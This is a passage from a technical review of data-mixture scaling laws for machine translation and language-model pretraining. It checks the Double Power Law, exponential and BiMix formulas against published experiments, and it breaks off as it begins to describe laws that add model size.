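For the 260,000 Chinese pairs, the prediction of 34% looks too high. The observed peak was at 20%, but the formula predicts that raising the share from 20% to 30% should lower the loss by another 0.07. However, Chen and colleagues report the peak in BLEU, which need not peak where the loss is lowest. The predicted curve is also very flat near its minimum. By our calculation, any share between 25% and 45% comes within 0.03 of the lowest loss, so small measurement errors could move the observed peak a long way. Chen and colleagues also give 40% to 90% as an example of the range in which both tasks get worse together, which would fit a minimum at 34%.

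Hindi is a better check because it also had 260,000 pairs and Chen and colleagues published its losses. They trained it alongside 4.6 million German pairs, set the shares by temperature sampling, and averaged each result over three runs. We calculated the Hindi share from each temperature and chose M so that the formula matches the lowest measured loss.

| Temperature | Hindi share | Measured loss | Predicted loss |
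|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 36% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 43% | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 49% | 2.69 | 2.56 |

The lowest measured loss is at 36%, close to the predicted 34%, even though the formula's coefficients come from French and German. But from 36% to 49%, the measured loss rises by 0.18, while the formula predicts a rise of only 0.05. Fitting M to all five points would change the individual errors but not these two rises. A developer could use the formula to find a good share for Hindi here, but would underestimate the harm from exceeding it.

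The Romanian experiments test a different dataset size. For 610,320 pairs, the formula gives a best share of 47%. On the same Romanian data, Xin and colleagues found that about 30% worked best, and Choi and colleagues found 40%. Both groups used models with three encoder and three decoder layers, like the 64-million-parameter model, but trained them differently. The gap between their results shows how much the training procedure can move the turning point.

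### Training length and order

The formula probably mispredicts Romanian because it omits the training budget, D. Doubling the number of training steps doubles the repetitions but leaves the predicted loss unchanged. Xin and colleagues trained for almost 400,000 steps, with 1,024 sentence pairs in each. By our calculation, a full run at a 30% share goes over the Romanian data about 200 times. The predicted best share of 47% gives only about 50 passes with the budget Chen and colleagues used, at 30 tokens per pair. Longer training should lower the best share, and both observed values are below the prediction.

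Because the formula leaves out the budget, it is also risky to fit it on short runs and apply it to a long one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes this risk in mixture experiments generally, since a small trial and the final run can use the same proportions but repeat the data very different numbers of times. Applying the fitted coefficients to a different model size is similarly risky, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate new exponents for their larger models.

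The order of training also matters, but the formula assumes that the sampling proportions stay fixed. Choi and colleagues trained a model on French alone for 400,000 steps, then on French and Romanian together for 50,000. The model reached a lower Romanian loss than any fixed mixture they tried, while processing fewer Romanian examples. The best Romanian share in the second phase was 50%, compared with 40% for a fixed mixture. The short second phase left less time for overfitting, and training on French first gave the model a better starting point. Choi and colleagues also tried stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, but with fixed mixtures it did not lower the loss as much as changing the order did.

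## Testing the Double Power Law on new languages, data sizes and task counts

Chen and colleagues fitted the Double Power Law on French and German, then applied it to other language pairs and to the mixtures of French, German and Chinese, refitting only M. They concluded that the law holds across languages, amounts of data and numbers of tasks.

M only moves a curve up or down, so these tests check each curve's shape but not its level. The shape is enough for choosing proportions, but a developer who wants to know whether German will reach a loss of 1.5 must first train at least one model on German to measure the curve's level.

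The losses that Chen and colleagues published for German and Hindi show how much we can predict from one such run. In the table, we set German's M from the run with 95% German and calculated the rest from the formula.

| German share | Measured loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 81% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 64% | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| 57% | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| 51% | 1.68 | 1.58 |

The formula works well down to about 80%, but over the whole range it predicts a rise of 0.17, compared with a measured rise of 0.27. Chen and colleagues included both this language and this dataset size in the fit, so the error doesn't come from extrapolating to a new language. It may come from the capacity term, which they fitted to French alone.

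### Ten languages into English

All the runs so far translate out of English. Chen and colleagues also trained models to translate ten languages into English, with datasets from 80,000 sentence pairs (Gujarati) to 10 million (French). With the old coefficients, R-squared was 0.86 for languages with scarce data and 0.92 for those with abundant data. Changing γ from −0.33 to −0.25 raised these scores to 0.91 and 0.97. The higher scores are weaker evidence for the law because γ was adjusted for the new translation direction.

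The new γ is also hard to reconcile with what Chen and colleagues report. They describe a more pronounced collapse of the Pareto front when translating into English, and take the change in γ as a sign of how much overfitting matters there. By our calculation, the change weakens the overfitting term for every dataset below 1 million pairs and strengthens it only for larger ones. For 260,000 pairs, the data factor falls from 1.06 to 0.90, and the best share rises from 34% to 38%. For Gujarati, the best share rises from 23% to 28%. A simpler explanation for the stronger collapse is that Gujarati and Turkish, with 80,000 and 180,000 pairs, had less data than any language in the earlier experiments. The formula predicts an early turning point for them with either value of γ.

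### Whether the other languages matter

Like the law of Fernandes et al., the Double Power Law assumes that a task's loss depends only on its own proportion. He et al. criticise both laws for this assumption, and their experiments show that whether it holds depends on how the languages are grouped. In one experiment, they held the Romance languages at a fixed share of a language model's training data and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic languages, and the Romance loss hardly changed. In another, they divided the Indic languages between two groups, and giving more data to one group lowered the loss on the other.

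So the mixtures of French, German and Chinese were an easy test of the assumption, since French is a Romance language, German is Germanic and Chinese belongs to neither family. The ten-language runs were a harder test because they included Hindi and Gujarati, which are related. A single R-squared for all the scarce languages can't show whether Gujarati benefited from Hindi, and the refitted M would absorb any benefit that was the same at every share.

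### Choosing proportions with the law

Chen and colleagues then used the formula as intended, to choose sampling proportions. From the dataset sizes, they solved for the proportions with the lowest predicted average loss, then trained with those proportions. One experiment had two tasks, translating English to German (4.6 million pairs) and to Hindi (260,000). The other added French (10 million) and Chinese (260,000).

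They compared the law with five sampling temperatures and with two methods, PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine. Both methods compare the updates that different tasks would make to the model at each training step, and adjust them when they conflict. Every result is an average over three runs. A higher BLEU score is better.

| Method | Loss, two tasks | BLEU, two tasks | Loss, four tasks | BLEU, four tasks |
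|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.31 | 22.5 | 2.77 | 19.7 |
| Temperature 2 | 2.00 | 23.4 | 2.43 | 21.8 |
| Temperature 5 | 2.03 | 23.1 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Temperature 10 | 2.10 | 22.3 | 2.43 | 21.6 |
| Temperature 100 | 2.19 | 18.5 | 2.48 | 21.3 |
| PCGrad | 2.30 | 22.5 | 2.81 | 19.6 |
| Gradient Vaccine | 2.19 | 23.1 | 2.89 | 19.4 |
| Double Power Law | 1.99 | 23.7 | 2.41 | 21.9 |

The law comes first in every column, but its lead over the best temperature is only 0.01 in loss in both experiments, and 0.3 and 0.1 in BLEU. With four tasks, the law also scores higher on two other automatic measures of translation quality, BERTScore and COMET, by 0.4 and 0.5 points out of 100.

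The margin with four tasks could hardly have been larger, because the formula and temperature sampling give nearly the same mixture. By our calculation, the formula recommends about 32% French, 29% German and 19% each for Chinese and Hindi, while a temperature of 5 gives 35%, 30% and 17% each. The formula predicts a difference of only 0.003 in average loss between them. The mixtures differ more with two tasks, where the formula recommends 28% Hindi and a temperature of 2 gives 19%, for a predicted gain of 0.02.

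Another result suggests how much of these margins could be chance. Chen and colleagues also used the formula to find the best mixture for Hindi alone. It gave 34% Hindi, while a temperature of 5 gives 36%. Moving between these two shares should change the Hindi loss by about 0.001, but the measured losses were 2.45 and 2.51, and the BLEU scores were 12.6 and 12.2. Chen and colleagues report the BLEU gain as statistically significant, but two percentage points of Hindi are unlikely to have caused it. German also did slightly worse in the run that gave it slightly more data (1.57 against 1.55). If nearly identical mixtures can differ by 0.06 in one task's loss, an advantage of 0.01 in the average loss is not evidence that the law found a better mixture.

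The law's mixture matched the best of five temperatures, and finding it didn't require testing any of them. This is useful because a bad temperature can raise the loss substantially. With two tasks, a temperature of 1 gives an average loss 0.32 higher than the law's mixture.

The large lead over the gradient methods is weak evidence for the law, because almost any temperature above 1 also beats them. PCGrad's losses are close to those at a temperature of 1 in both experiments, and so are Gradient Vaccine's with four tasks. One would expect this if both methods drew examples in their natural proportions and so trained very little on the scarce languages.

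### What the saving leaves out

Chen and colleagues say that their method needs only a fifth to a half of the total training budget. They get the fifth by comparing one run at the law's proportions with five runs at five temperatures. They get the half by comparing that run with the gradient methods, which took 2.1 times as long as an ordinary run with two tasks and 3.2 times as long with four.

Neither figure includes the runs used to fit the formula. If the sampling proportion changed in steps of ten percentage points in each of the three series used for fitting, there were 27 such runs. A developer starting from scratch would then need 28 runs for the first mixture, compared with five for the temperature search, and the law would require fewer total runs only from the seventh mixture on.

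Developers who can reuse the published coefficients get this saving, but Chen and colleagues advise that they can rely on the fitted law when the model and the training settings, including the batch size and number of steps, stay the same.

### Doubling the training steps

Their four-task experiment doesn't meet this condition. They doubled the maximum number of steps because there was more data, but kept the coefficients fitted to the shorter runs. Chinese and Hindi both had 260,000 pairs, so they had the same share at each temperature and the formula gives them the same curve. The table shows our calculation of how each loss differs from its value at a 21% share.

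| Share of each scarce language | Hindi, measured | Chinese, measured | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | +0.73 | +0.96 | +1.32 |
| 8% | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.36 |
| 17% | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The measured curves flatten earlier than the predicted one. The formula predicts that going from 8% to 21% lowers each loss by 0.36, but the measured losses fell by only 0.11 and 0.16. Both measured losses are lowest at 21%, while the predicted losses fall until 34%. The rises at 25% are small enough to be chance, although they occur in both languages.

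Longer training would produce this pattern, because it gives a scarce language twice as many tokens at any given share. At 30 tokens per pair, 21% of the longer run is about 107 passes over the Hindi data. In the shorter run with two tasks, the predicted best share of 34% is about 87 passes, so the numbers of passes are much closer than the shares. However, Chen and colleagues also changed the number of tasks, so some of the difference could come from having four languages in one model.

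*Repetition Mismatch* isolates the effect of training length in language models. It mixes 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text and finds the best mixture for the same model at several training lengths. Training about 16 times as long lowered the best share of Wikipedia text by 25 percentage points for a model with 30 million parameters and by 85 points for one with 1.17 billion.

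### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also estimated new exponents for two larger models, keeping the other coefficients at the smallest model's values. As model size increased, β rose quickly, from 1.21 to 2.41 to 3.43, and α rose slowly. They concluded that larger models overfit scarce languages more severely and are more likely to reach the collapsed part of the front as those languages' shares increase.

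In the formula, however, the overfitting term contains (1.18p)^β, and 1.18p is below 1 whenever p is below about 85%. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a higher β means less predicted overfitting at most shares that a developer would consider. We calculated the last four columns of this table for a task with 260,000 pairs.

| Parameters | Maximum tokens | α | β | Overfitting term at 34% | Overfitting term at 90% | Best share | Rise in loss from best share to 90% |
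|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 2 billion | 0.20 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 34% | 0.42 |
| 102 million | 2 billion | 0.25 | 2.41 | 0.12 | 1.23 | 46% | 0.62 |
| 317 million | 32 billion | 0.27 | 3.43 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 52% | 0.77 |

Chen and colleagues are right that the curve becomes steeper beyond its turning point. But the turning point moves from 34% to 52%, so the formula predicts a wider safe range for larger models.

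That is probably an artefact of the fit. The largest model trained on up to 16 times as many tokens, because it failed to converge on the shorter schedule. For that model, 52% of the budget is about 2,100 passes over 260,000 pairs, compared with 87 passes at the smallest model's best share. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may have cut some runs short, but it's hard to believe a larger model could make good use of so much more repetition. Because the other coefficients were held fixed, the change in β may partly reflect changes that belong in them, such as in q, which sets the overall size of the overfitting term.

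Sedova and colleagues provide a better test because they trained language models of five sizes on the same 100 million tokens of German mixed with English. With 20% German, the larger models eventually overfitted, while the smallest ones levelled off or were still improving. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion but goes against the turning points implied by their coefficients. The larger models also reached a lower German loss before they began to overfit, which the exponents can't show. A developer with scarce data therefore still gains from a larger model, provided the German share is low enough.

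The experiments of Sedova and colleagues also show that an effect of training length can easily be mistaken for an effect of model size. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one saw over five times as many tokens. By our calculation, each model had made about 20 passes over the German text by the end of training at its best share. Training length and model size are also confounded for Chen and colleagues' largest model. Only their two smaller models, which trained on the same number of tokens, allow a comparison of size alone.

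### Very large datasets

The overfitting term becomes negative above about 8.2 million pairs, which also affects the recommended mixtures. In the four-task experiment, French was just above this size, and setting its overfitting term to zero would change its recommended share by less than one percentage point.

The error grows with the dataset. For the Romanian experiments, which used 40.9 million French pairs, the formula gives an optimal Romanian share of 28% if both languages are weighted equally, or 32% if the negative term is set to zero. With the γ of −0.25 that suited translation into English, the sign changes at 16 million pairs instead, so the limit depends heavily on γ.

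### Later use of the law

He and colleagues cite the law without refitting it. So do Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Upsample or Upweight?*, but they raise two objections. One is that the best temperature depends on a dataset's difficulty as well as its size. The Double Power Law can represent difficulty only through M, which does not affect the best share. The four-task experiment partly supports each side. Chinese and Hindi had equal amounts of data and did best at the same temperature, as the law requires, though with only five temperatures tested, a small difference could have been missed. But Chinese gained more than Hindi as their shares rose from 1.7% to 21%, so their curves have different shapes.

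The other objection concerns the search for a single best mixture. Li and colleagues trained translation models at a temperature of 5 for 30,000 steps, then at 1 for another 30,000. Languages with little data learn quickly in the first half and have less chance to overfit in the second. On the languages with the least data, this schedule matched the average BLEU of training at 5 throughout (32.4), and on those with the most data it scored higher (28.1 against 26.6). In a language model trained on four languages, the schedule gave a Swahili loss of 2.94, compared with 3.01 for the best of three fixed temperatures.

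Choi and colleagues had used the opposite order, adding the scarce language at the end of training. Li and colleagues compared the two orders on Chinese and Romanian and found that starting with the high temperature worked better for Romanian, but they trained for only 30,000 steps, far fewer than Choi and colleagues. Choi and colleagues also restarted the learning rate at the switch, because a model learns new tasks very slowly once the rate has decayed. Whichever order is better, the gains from both schedules exceed the 0.01 difference in loss between the law's mixtures and the best temperatures.

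## Language-model pretraining: exponential and power-law mixing curves

Large language models first learn to predict text from a broad collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In this stage, the tasks in the mixture are kinds of text, called domains, such as web pages, books and computer code. In 2024, two groups proposed laws for the loss on each domain. Ye and colleagues used an exponential curve that depends on every domain's share of the mixture. In *BIMIX*, Ge, Ma and colleagues used a power law that depends only on the domain's own share, as the translation laws do.

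### The exponential curve

Ye and colleagues began with two domains, code from GitHub and web pages from Pile-CC. Both belong to the Pile, a public collection of training text. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, giving GitHub five different shares from 25% to 75%. When they subtracted a constant from a domain's loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose:

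L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i p_i)

Here c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and t_i is negative. Each extra percentage point in the share removes the same fraction of the loss above c_i. If t_i is −2.6, ten extra points remove 23% of that excess, whether the share rises from 5% to 15% or from 80% to 90%. Under a power law, each doubling of the share removes a fixed fraction.

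Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because its predicted loss goes to infinity as the sampling share p approaches 0. Real losses stay below about 10, because a model with no code in its training data still learns something useful about code from other text. The exponential gives a finite loss of c_i + k_i at p = 0.

This argument concerns small shares, which the two-domain experiment did not test. Between 25% and 75%, the two kinds of curve are almost indistinguishable. By our calculation, an exponential that matches the capacity term of the Double Power Law, 1.70p^(−0.20), at 25%, 50% and 75% stays within 0.008 of it throughout that range. The choice of curve matters most for domains with a small share, because the same exponential is 0.44 lower than the power law at a 5% share and 1.5 lower at 1%.

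### Four formulas for three domains

Ye and colleagues extended the law to three domains by adding books. They considered every mixture of the three in steps of 12.5 percentage points and dropped those that would use up all the text in a domain. By our count, this removed 13 of 45 mixtures, leaving 32. They compared four formulas that treat all domains alike and reduce to the exponential curve when there are two domains. The table gives the average absolute error on the eight mixtures held out of the fit.

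| Formula for L_i | Coefficients | GitHub | Books | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_i + sum over j of k_ij exp(t_ij p_j) | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| c_i + k_i × sum over j of exp(t_ij p_j) | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| c_i + k_i exp(product over j of t_ij p_j) | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| c_i + k_i exp(sum over j of t_ij p_j) | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Midpoint of the fitted losses | none | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

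The product formula does badly for a simple reason. If any share is 0, the whole product is 0, so every mixture that lacks a domain gets the same predicted loss. The first formula is slightly more accurate than the fourth on GitHub and web pages, but it needs 2K + 1 coefficients for each loss, compared with K + 2. Ye and colleagues chose the fourth:

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 p_1 + t_i2 p_2 + … + t_iK p_K)

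The formula's errors are 13 to 24 times smaller than those of the midpoint guess. The held-out mixtures were drawn at random from the same grid as the fitted ones, so this tests interpolation. When fitted to seven mixtures of Wikipedia, ArXiv papers and StackExchange posts, the formula also predicted three held-out mixtures well.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to models with 160 million parameters on six sets of two, three or seven domains. The average R-squared was 0.991, measured on the runs used for fitting, not on new mixtures.

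### What the coefficients mean

The coefficient t_ij links training on domain j to the loss on domain i. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative value to mean that training on j helps with i, and a positive value to mean that it hurts. When they fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile, most coefficients between different domains were close to zero. Training on dialogue helped with internet text, while training on symbolic text (code and mathematics) hurt performance on prose.

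The signs are less informative than this suggests. Because the shares sum to 1, adding the same number a to all of one domain's coefficients multiplies the exponential by e^a. Dividing k_i by e^a cancels the change, so the predictions stay the same even though some signs may flip. Only differences between coefficients have a fixed meaning. For example, t_i1 − t_i2 shows how domain i's loss changes when some of domain 2's share goes to domain 1. A positive coefficient for symbolic text may just mean that symbolic text helps a model predict prose less than the other domains do.

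The formula also can't separate the effect of competition for capacity from the effect of having fewer useful tokens, because at a fixed training budget the same coefficients capture both. Dai and Zheng later modelled the competition explicitly and reported a closer fit with fewer coefficients.

If all the other domains have the same coefficient for domain i, the loss on domain i depends only on p_i, not on how the remaining share is divided among them. The many near-zero coefficients suggest that broad domains are often close to this case. Ye and colleagues' formula can therefore represent BiMix's simpler assumption, though with a differently shaped curve.

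### Predicting a large run from small ones

The exponential law holds for one model size and one training budget, so Ye and colleagues extrapolated from small runs to a large one in three stages. They used 20 mixtures of the seven domains in the RedPajama dataset to find the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

1. They trained models with 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each mixture for 30,000 steps, or 30 billion tokens. They fitted a power law to each learning curve and predicted the loss at 100,000 steps.
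2. For each mixture, they fitted a power law to the four predicted losses and used it to predict the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model.
3. They fitted the mixing law to the 20 resulting predictions and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

They separated the first two stages because fitting the effects of steps and model size together proved unstable. The short runs used the learning-rate schedule of a 100,000-step run, so each short learning curve was the beginning of a longer one.

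Ye and colleagues wanted a low loss on the Pile, whose domains don't match RedPajama's. They therefore treated the validation loss as a weighted sum of losses on hidden domains, each with its own exponential, and estimated the weights as part of the fit. With their default of 30 hidden domains, the formula has, by our calculation, more than 200 distinct coefficients to fit to 20 losses. They liken the formula to a small neural network and combine many fits to stabilise it. The accuracy of the five-coefficient formula on three domains is therefore little evidence for this version. But in a separate test with five domains, this version predicted the total loss better than the sum of five separately fitted laws.

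The chosen mixture cut general web text from 82% to 37.5% and raised ArXiv papers from 2.5% to 25%. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on it matched the default mixture's final performance in 73% of the steps. Ye and colleagues estimate that the default would need 48% more steps to match the new mixture's final loss. The new mixture also beat those from DoReMi and DoGE, two methods that adjust the shares while training a small model. Part of the gain probably comes from matching the test set, the Pile, which has a much larger share of academic text than the training data, RedPajama.

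### Errors and cost of the three stages

Ye and colleagues checked the first two stages separately. Extrapolating from 30,000 to 100,000 steps gave an average error of 0.02 for the smallest model on three mixtures. Predicting the 410-million-parameter model's loss from the three smaller models gave an error of 0.003. Excluding embedding parameters, that model was only 1.5 times as large as the largest one used for fitting, while the model in the final prediction was 2.7 times as large.

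An error of 0.02 is large compared with the gain. By our calculation from the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, increasing a 100-billion-token budget by 48% lowers the loss by about 0.026. But an error shared by every mixture wouldn't affect which one is chosen. The predictions for the 1-billion-parameter models were too low, but they ranked the default and new mixtures correctly. Ye and colleagues warn that errors can build up across the stages. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports more accurate predictions from a law that includes model size.

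By our calculation, the 80 small runs also used about 4.5 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter run they were meant to improve, and the new mixture saved 27% of that run. The final run would have to be about 17 times as large for the saving to equal the compute used by the small runs, assuming the fitted laws still held and the gain stayed the same. Ye and colleagues expect the small runs to need only between a fiftieth and a fifth of the final run's compute if the step and size laws can extrapolate over 100 to 1,000 times the compute. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the method uses 5.36 × 10^19 operations, but the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.2 × 10^21.

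### Continual pretraining

The two-domain law has a cheaper use in continual pretraining, where developers train an existing model further on new kinds of text. Too much new text makes the model worse on the old. If p is the share of old text and L₀ is the model's original loss on it, the share that keeps this loss unchanged is

p = (1/t) ln((L₀ − c)/k)

Ye and colleagues tested this on a 70-million-parameter model pretrained on the Pile. They trained it on 10 billion more tokens, using four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, and calculated the critical share from the fitted curve. A model trained with that share kept roughly its original loss on the Pile and improved on Python. The calculation needs no extrapolation to a larger model or a longer run, but the evidence comes from one small model and one pair of domains.

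### BiMix: a power law in the domain's own share

BiMix includes the training budget, D, in the formula:

L_i = (B_i/D^(b_i) + E_i) × C_i/p_i^(g_i)

At a fixed share, the loss falls as a power of D towards a floor. At a fixed budget, the bracket is constant, so loss plotted against share is a straight line on log-log axes. If g_i is 0.05, each doubling of the share lowers the whole loss by 3.4%, regardless of how long training runs.

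In BiMix, the floor depends on the share. As D grows without limit, the loss approaches E_i C_i/p_i^(g_i), so no amount of training makes up for a small share. In Fernandes and colleagues' translation law, by contrast, the share affects only the part of the loss above a fixed constant. Limited model capacity could explain why BiMix's floor depends on the share, because a small model may have little capacity for a rare domain. Ge and colleagues can't test this explanation because all the models in their fit are the same size.

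The main attraction of BiMix is that it needs only five coefficients per domain to cover every training budget. For the 22 domains of the Pile, that makes 110, compared with 528 for the exponential law at a single budget. Under both laws, one coefficient in each domain's loss is redundant. In BiMix, for example, doubling C_i and halving B_i and E_i leaves the predicted loss unchanged. Each training run provides one final loss per domain, so the exponential law needs at least K + 1 runs for K domains, or 23 for the Pile. Ge and colleagues suggest that two mixtures could be enough for BiMix, because they fit it to losses measured throughout training.

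### How hard the BiMix tests were

Ge and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on the Pile and on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama with seven domains. Each run lasted about 100 billion tokens, with a measurement every 5 billion. In the first test, they left out the final measurement and predicted it from the earlier ones. The mean relative error was below 0.2% on both datasets, and the worst error for any domain was 0.95%.

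These small errors are weak evidence of predictive accuracy, because the prediction goes only from 95 to 100 billion tokens. We calculate from Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients that the loss of a model this size falls by about 0.15% over that range, so predicting no change would be about as accurate.

The second test is more demanding. Ge and colleagues fitted BiMix to four mixtures, whose shares they set using different measures of how varied or unpredictable each domain's text is. They then predicted the losses for the default mixture and for DoReMi's. On SlimPajama, general web pages from CommonCrawl made up 9% to 26% of the fitted mixtures but 52% and 55% of the test mixtures. By our count, six of the seven domains in the default mixture and all seven in DoReMi's had shares outside the fitted range. Despite this extrapolation, R-squared was at least 0.99 for every domain. On the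 Pile, the average R-squared was 0.97 and the lowest for any domain was 0.79.

However, Ge and colleagues calculated R-squared over the measurements within each run, so it measures the prediction errors relative to the large fall in loss during training. But a developer choosing a mixture needs to predict the much smaller differences between runs. BiMix did correctly predict that DoReMi's mixture would end with a lower loss than the default mixture on both datasets, but that is only one comparison per dataset.

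Ge and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama with their own best mixture and with Ye and colleagues' mixture. Models trained on their own mixture matched the default mixture's loss after 80,000 steps, while those trained on Ye and colleagues' mixture took 160,000. This doesn't show that the power law is the better curve, because Ye and colleagues had optimised their mixture for the Pile.

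### RegMix and the missing straight lines

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *REGMIX* that domains interact in more complex ways than such laws suggest. They trained 512 small models, each for 1 billion tokens, on random mixtures of 17 Pile domains, and plotted every domain's loss against its own share of the mixture on logarithmic axes. The plot was close to a straight line for DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics problems, but not for most domains, including the web pages of Pile-CC.

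This counts directly against BiMix, which predicts a straight line for every domain when model size and budget are fixed. If a domain's loss depended only on its own share, two mixtures with 10% web pages would have the same loss on web pages, whatever else they contained. Liu and colleagues suggest that DM Mathematics behaves differently because it is so unlike the other domains. That makes sense because a model can learn about web pages from many kinds of English text, but it can learn to solve equations from few other domains.

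Ge and colleagues did see straight lines, but each line had only six points, one for each mixture they tried per dataset. Random mixtures vary the other domains much more and include many shares close to 0, where the loss has to level off if other text helps. Liu and colleagues also used much smaller models and about a hundredth of the training tokens. BiMix may still be a good approximation for moderate shares in mixtures that resemble the ones it was fitted to.

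The plots don't contradict the exponential law, although Liu and colleagues criticise both. An exponential curve isn't a straight line on these axes, and it flattens at small shares. The law's coefficients for the other domains also allow different losses at the same share.

Another of their results is a better test of the exponential law. For a single domain, the law's predicted loss always rises with the weighted sum inside the exponential, so the law can rank mixtures no better than the best possible weighted sum. Liu and colleagues predicted the loss on Pile-CC with ordinary linear regression, which uses a weighted sum, and with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. On unseen mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.90 for linear regression and 0.98 for LightGBM. The exponential law might find better weights than linear regression did, but the gap suggests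 that some interactions don't fit into one weighted sum.

### Whether small models rank mixtures correctly

RegMix replaces the step and size laws with the assumption that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. They fitted LightGBM only to the small models, and its predicted ranking of the large models had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking.

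Ye and colleagues found less stable rankings. Of their 20 mixtures, at most 10 kept the same relative order across model sizes, and at most 11 across training lengths. The two findings are compatible because mixtures with almost equal losses can swap places without lowering the overall correlation much. Small models may therefore be good enough to rule out bad mixtures but unreliable for choosing between the best few.

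*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of mixing methods for the Olmo 3 language models, measured how well small models rank mixtures for a 1-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for models with 1 million. Liu and colleagues describe their small models as having 1 million parameters, but Chen, Murray and colleagues inspected the code and found that the number was closer to 15 million. By our calculation, the larger size would raise the compute for the 512 runs from about 2% of the compute for one large run to about 30%.

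### How many runs each curve needs

A flexible method such as LightGBM needs many runs, which helps explain why studies disagree about the best curve. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared several methods on mixtures of 24 web topics, predicting the loss on correct answers to 52 benchmark tasks. With 25 runs, a version of BiMix predicted held-out mixtures best. With 75 or more, the exponential law was best, and even 118 runs were too few for LightGBM.

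This did not test BiMix's central assumption. A benchmark task has no share of the training data, so Chen, Murray and colleagues changed the formula to sum 24 power laws, one for each topic. That version has 48 coefficients per task, compared with 25 for the exponential law, so it loses the original's advantage of having few coefficients.

The number of runs needed to fit the exponential law grew in proportion to the number of domains, and Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(K + 1) runs for K domains. Chen, Hu and colleagues used fewer, fitting the law to ten runs on seven domains, where each loss has eight distinct coefficients. The resulting mixture gave an average perplexity of 28.1, worse than the 26.4 from equal shares. Perplexity rose to 37.7 when the fitting runs had to be much shorter, together totalling half the length of the final run, with no step law to correct for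 their length.

With hundreds of domains, the choice of mixtures used to fit the curve can matter more than the choice of curve. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained 1,024 small models on random mixtures of 288 web domains, and none of the linear, exponential or LightGBM fits ranked new mixtures with a correlation above 0.39. The random mixtures were all close to the natural proportions, so their losses hardly differed. When each mixture instead gave every domain either its maximum share or nothing, with at most one exception, even the linear fit worked well. With 24 domains, all three fits did well under both kinds of sampling.

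When a domain is added, the exponential law needs a new coefficient in every existing loss, which requires new runs. BiMix needs only a curve for the new domain, provided the old curves stay the same. Chen, Murray and colleagues tried a shortcut that keeps the relative shares of the unchanged domains and recalculates only their total share and the shares of the domains that changed. Over five updates, ending with 64 domains, the shortcut kept 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything and used 74% fewer small runs.

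### Scarce domains and repeated text

Neither law can represent overfitting. In BiMix, a larger share always lowers a domain's loss. In the exponential law, moving share steadily from one domain to another changes the exponent at a constant rate, so each predicted loss only falls or only rises. Ye and colleagues get balanced mixtures from their law only by adding up several losses, some of which rise as others fall.

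Their experiments couldn't have revealed the problem. In the three-domain test they excluded the mixtures that used up a domain, and in the RedPajama experiment they limited each domain's share to U/D, so the number of repetitions, r, never exceeded 1.

BiMix's fitted runs probably repeated some text. One of the four mixtures allocated 7.2% of the Pile budget to Enron Emails, which Liu and colleagues list at 1.76 GiB. We calculate that this is about 16 passes, assuming four bytes per token. Overfitting may be one reason BiMix fits the Pile less well than SlimPajama, although Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the Pile's greater diversity and SlimPajama's more careful removal of duplicates.

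The omission also affects the recommended mixtures. By our calculation, the mixture that minimises the sum of BiMix's predicted losses gives each domain a share proportional to g_i L_i, its exponent times its predicted loss. The formula does not include the amount of unique data in each domain, so two domains with the same fitted curve get the same share even if one has 100 million tokens and the other 100 billion.

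More recent methods deal with scarcity by capping each domain's share. Chen, Murray and colleagues keep the exponential law but allow at most four passes over any domain in the final run, while Baniecki and colleagues allow only one. A cap prevents extreme repetition, but every pass below the limit still counts as equally useful. The recommended mixture also depends heavily on the limit. As Chen, Murray and colleagues relaxed it from two passes to no limit, the recommended share of software-development text kept rising, and the fitted law provided no basis for choosing where to stop.

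## Adding model size to the mixture law

The exponential law and BiMix both hold model size fixed, so a developer choosing a mixture for a larger model has to either extrapolate in separate stages or assume that the best mixture for a small model also suits a large one. Shukor and colleagues instead put model size, training budget and all the sampling proportions into one formula. They tested it on language models, multimodal models that process text and images together, and vision models.

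### The additive and joint laws

The simpler version, the additive law, takes the standard law of Hoffmann and colleagues and adds a term for the mixture:

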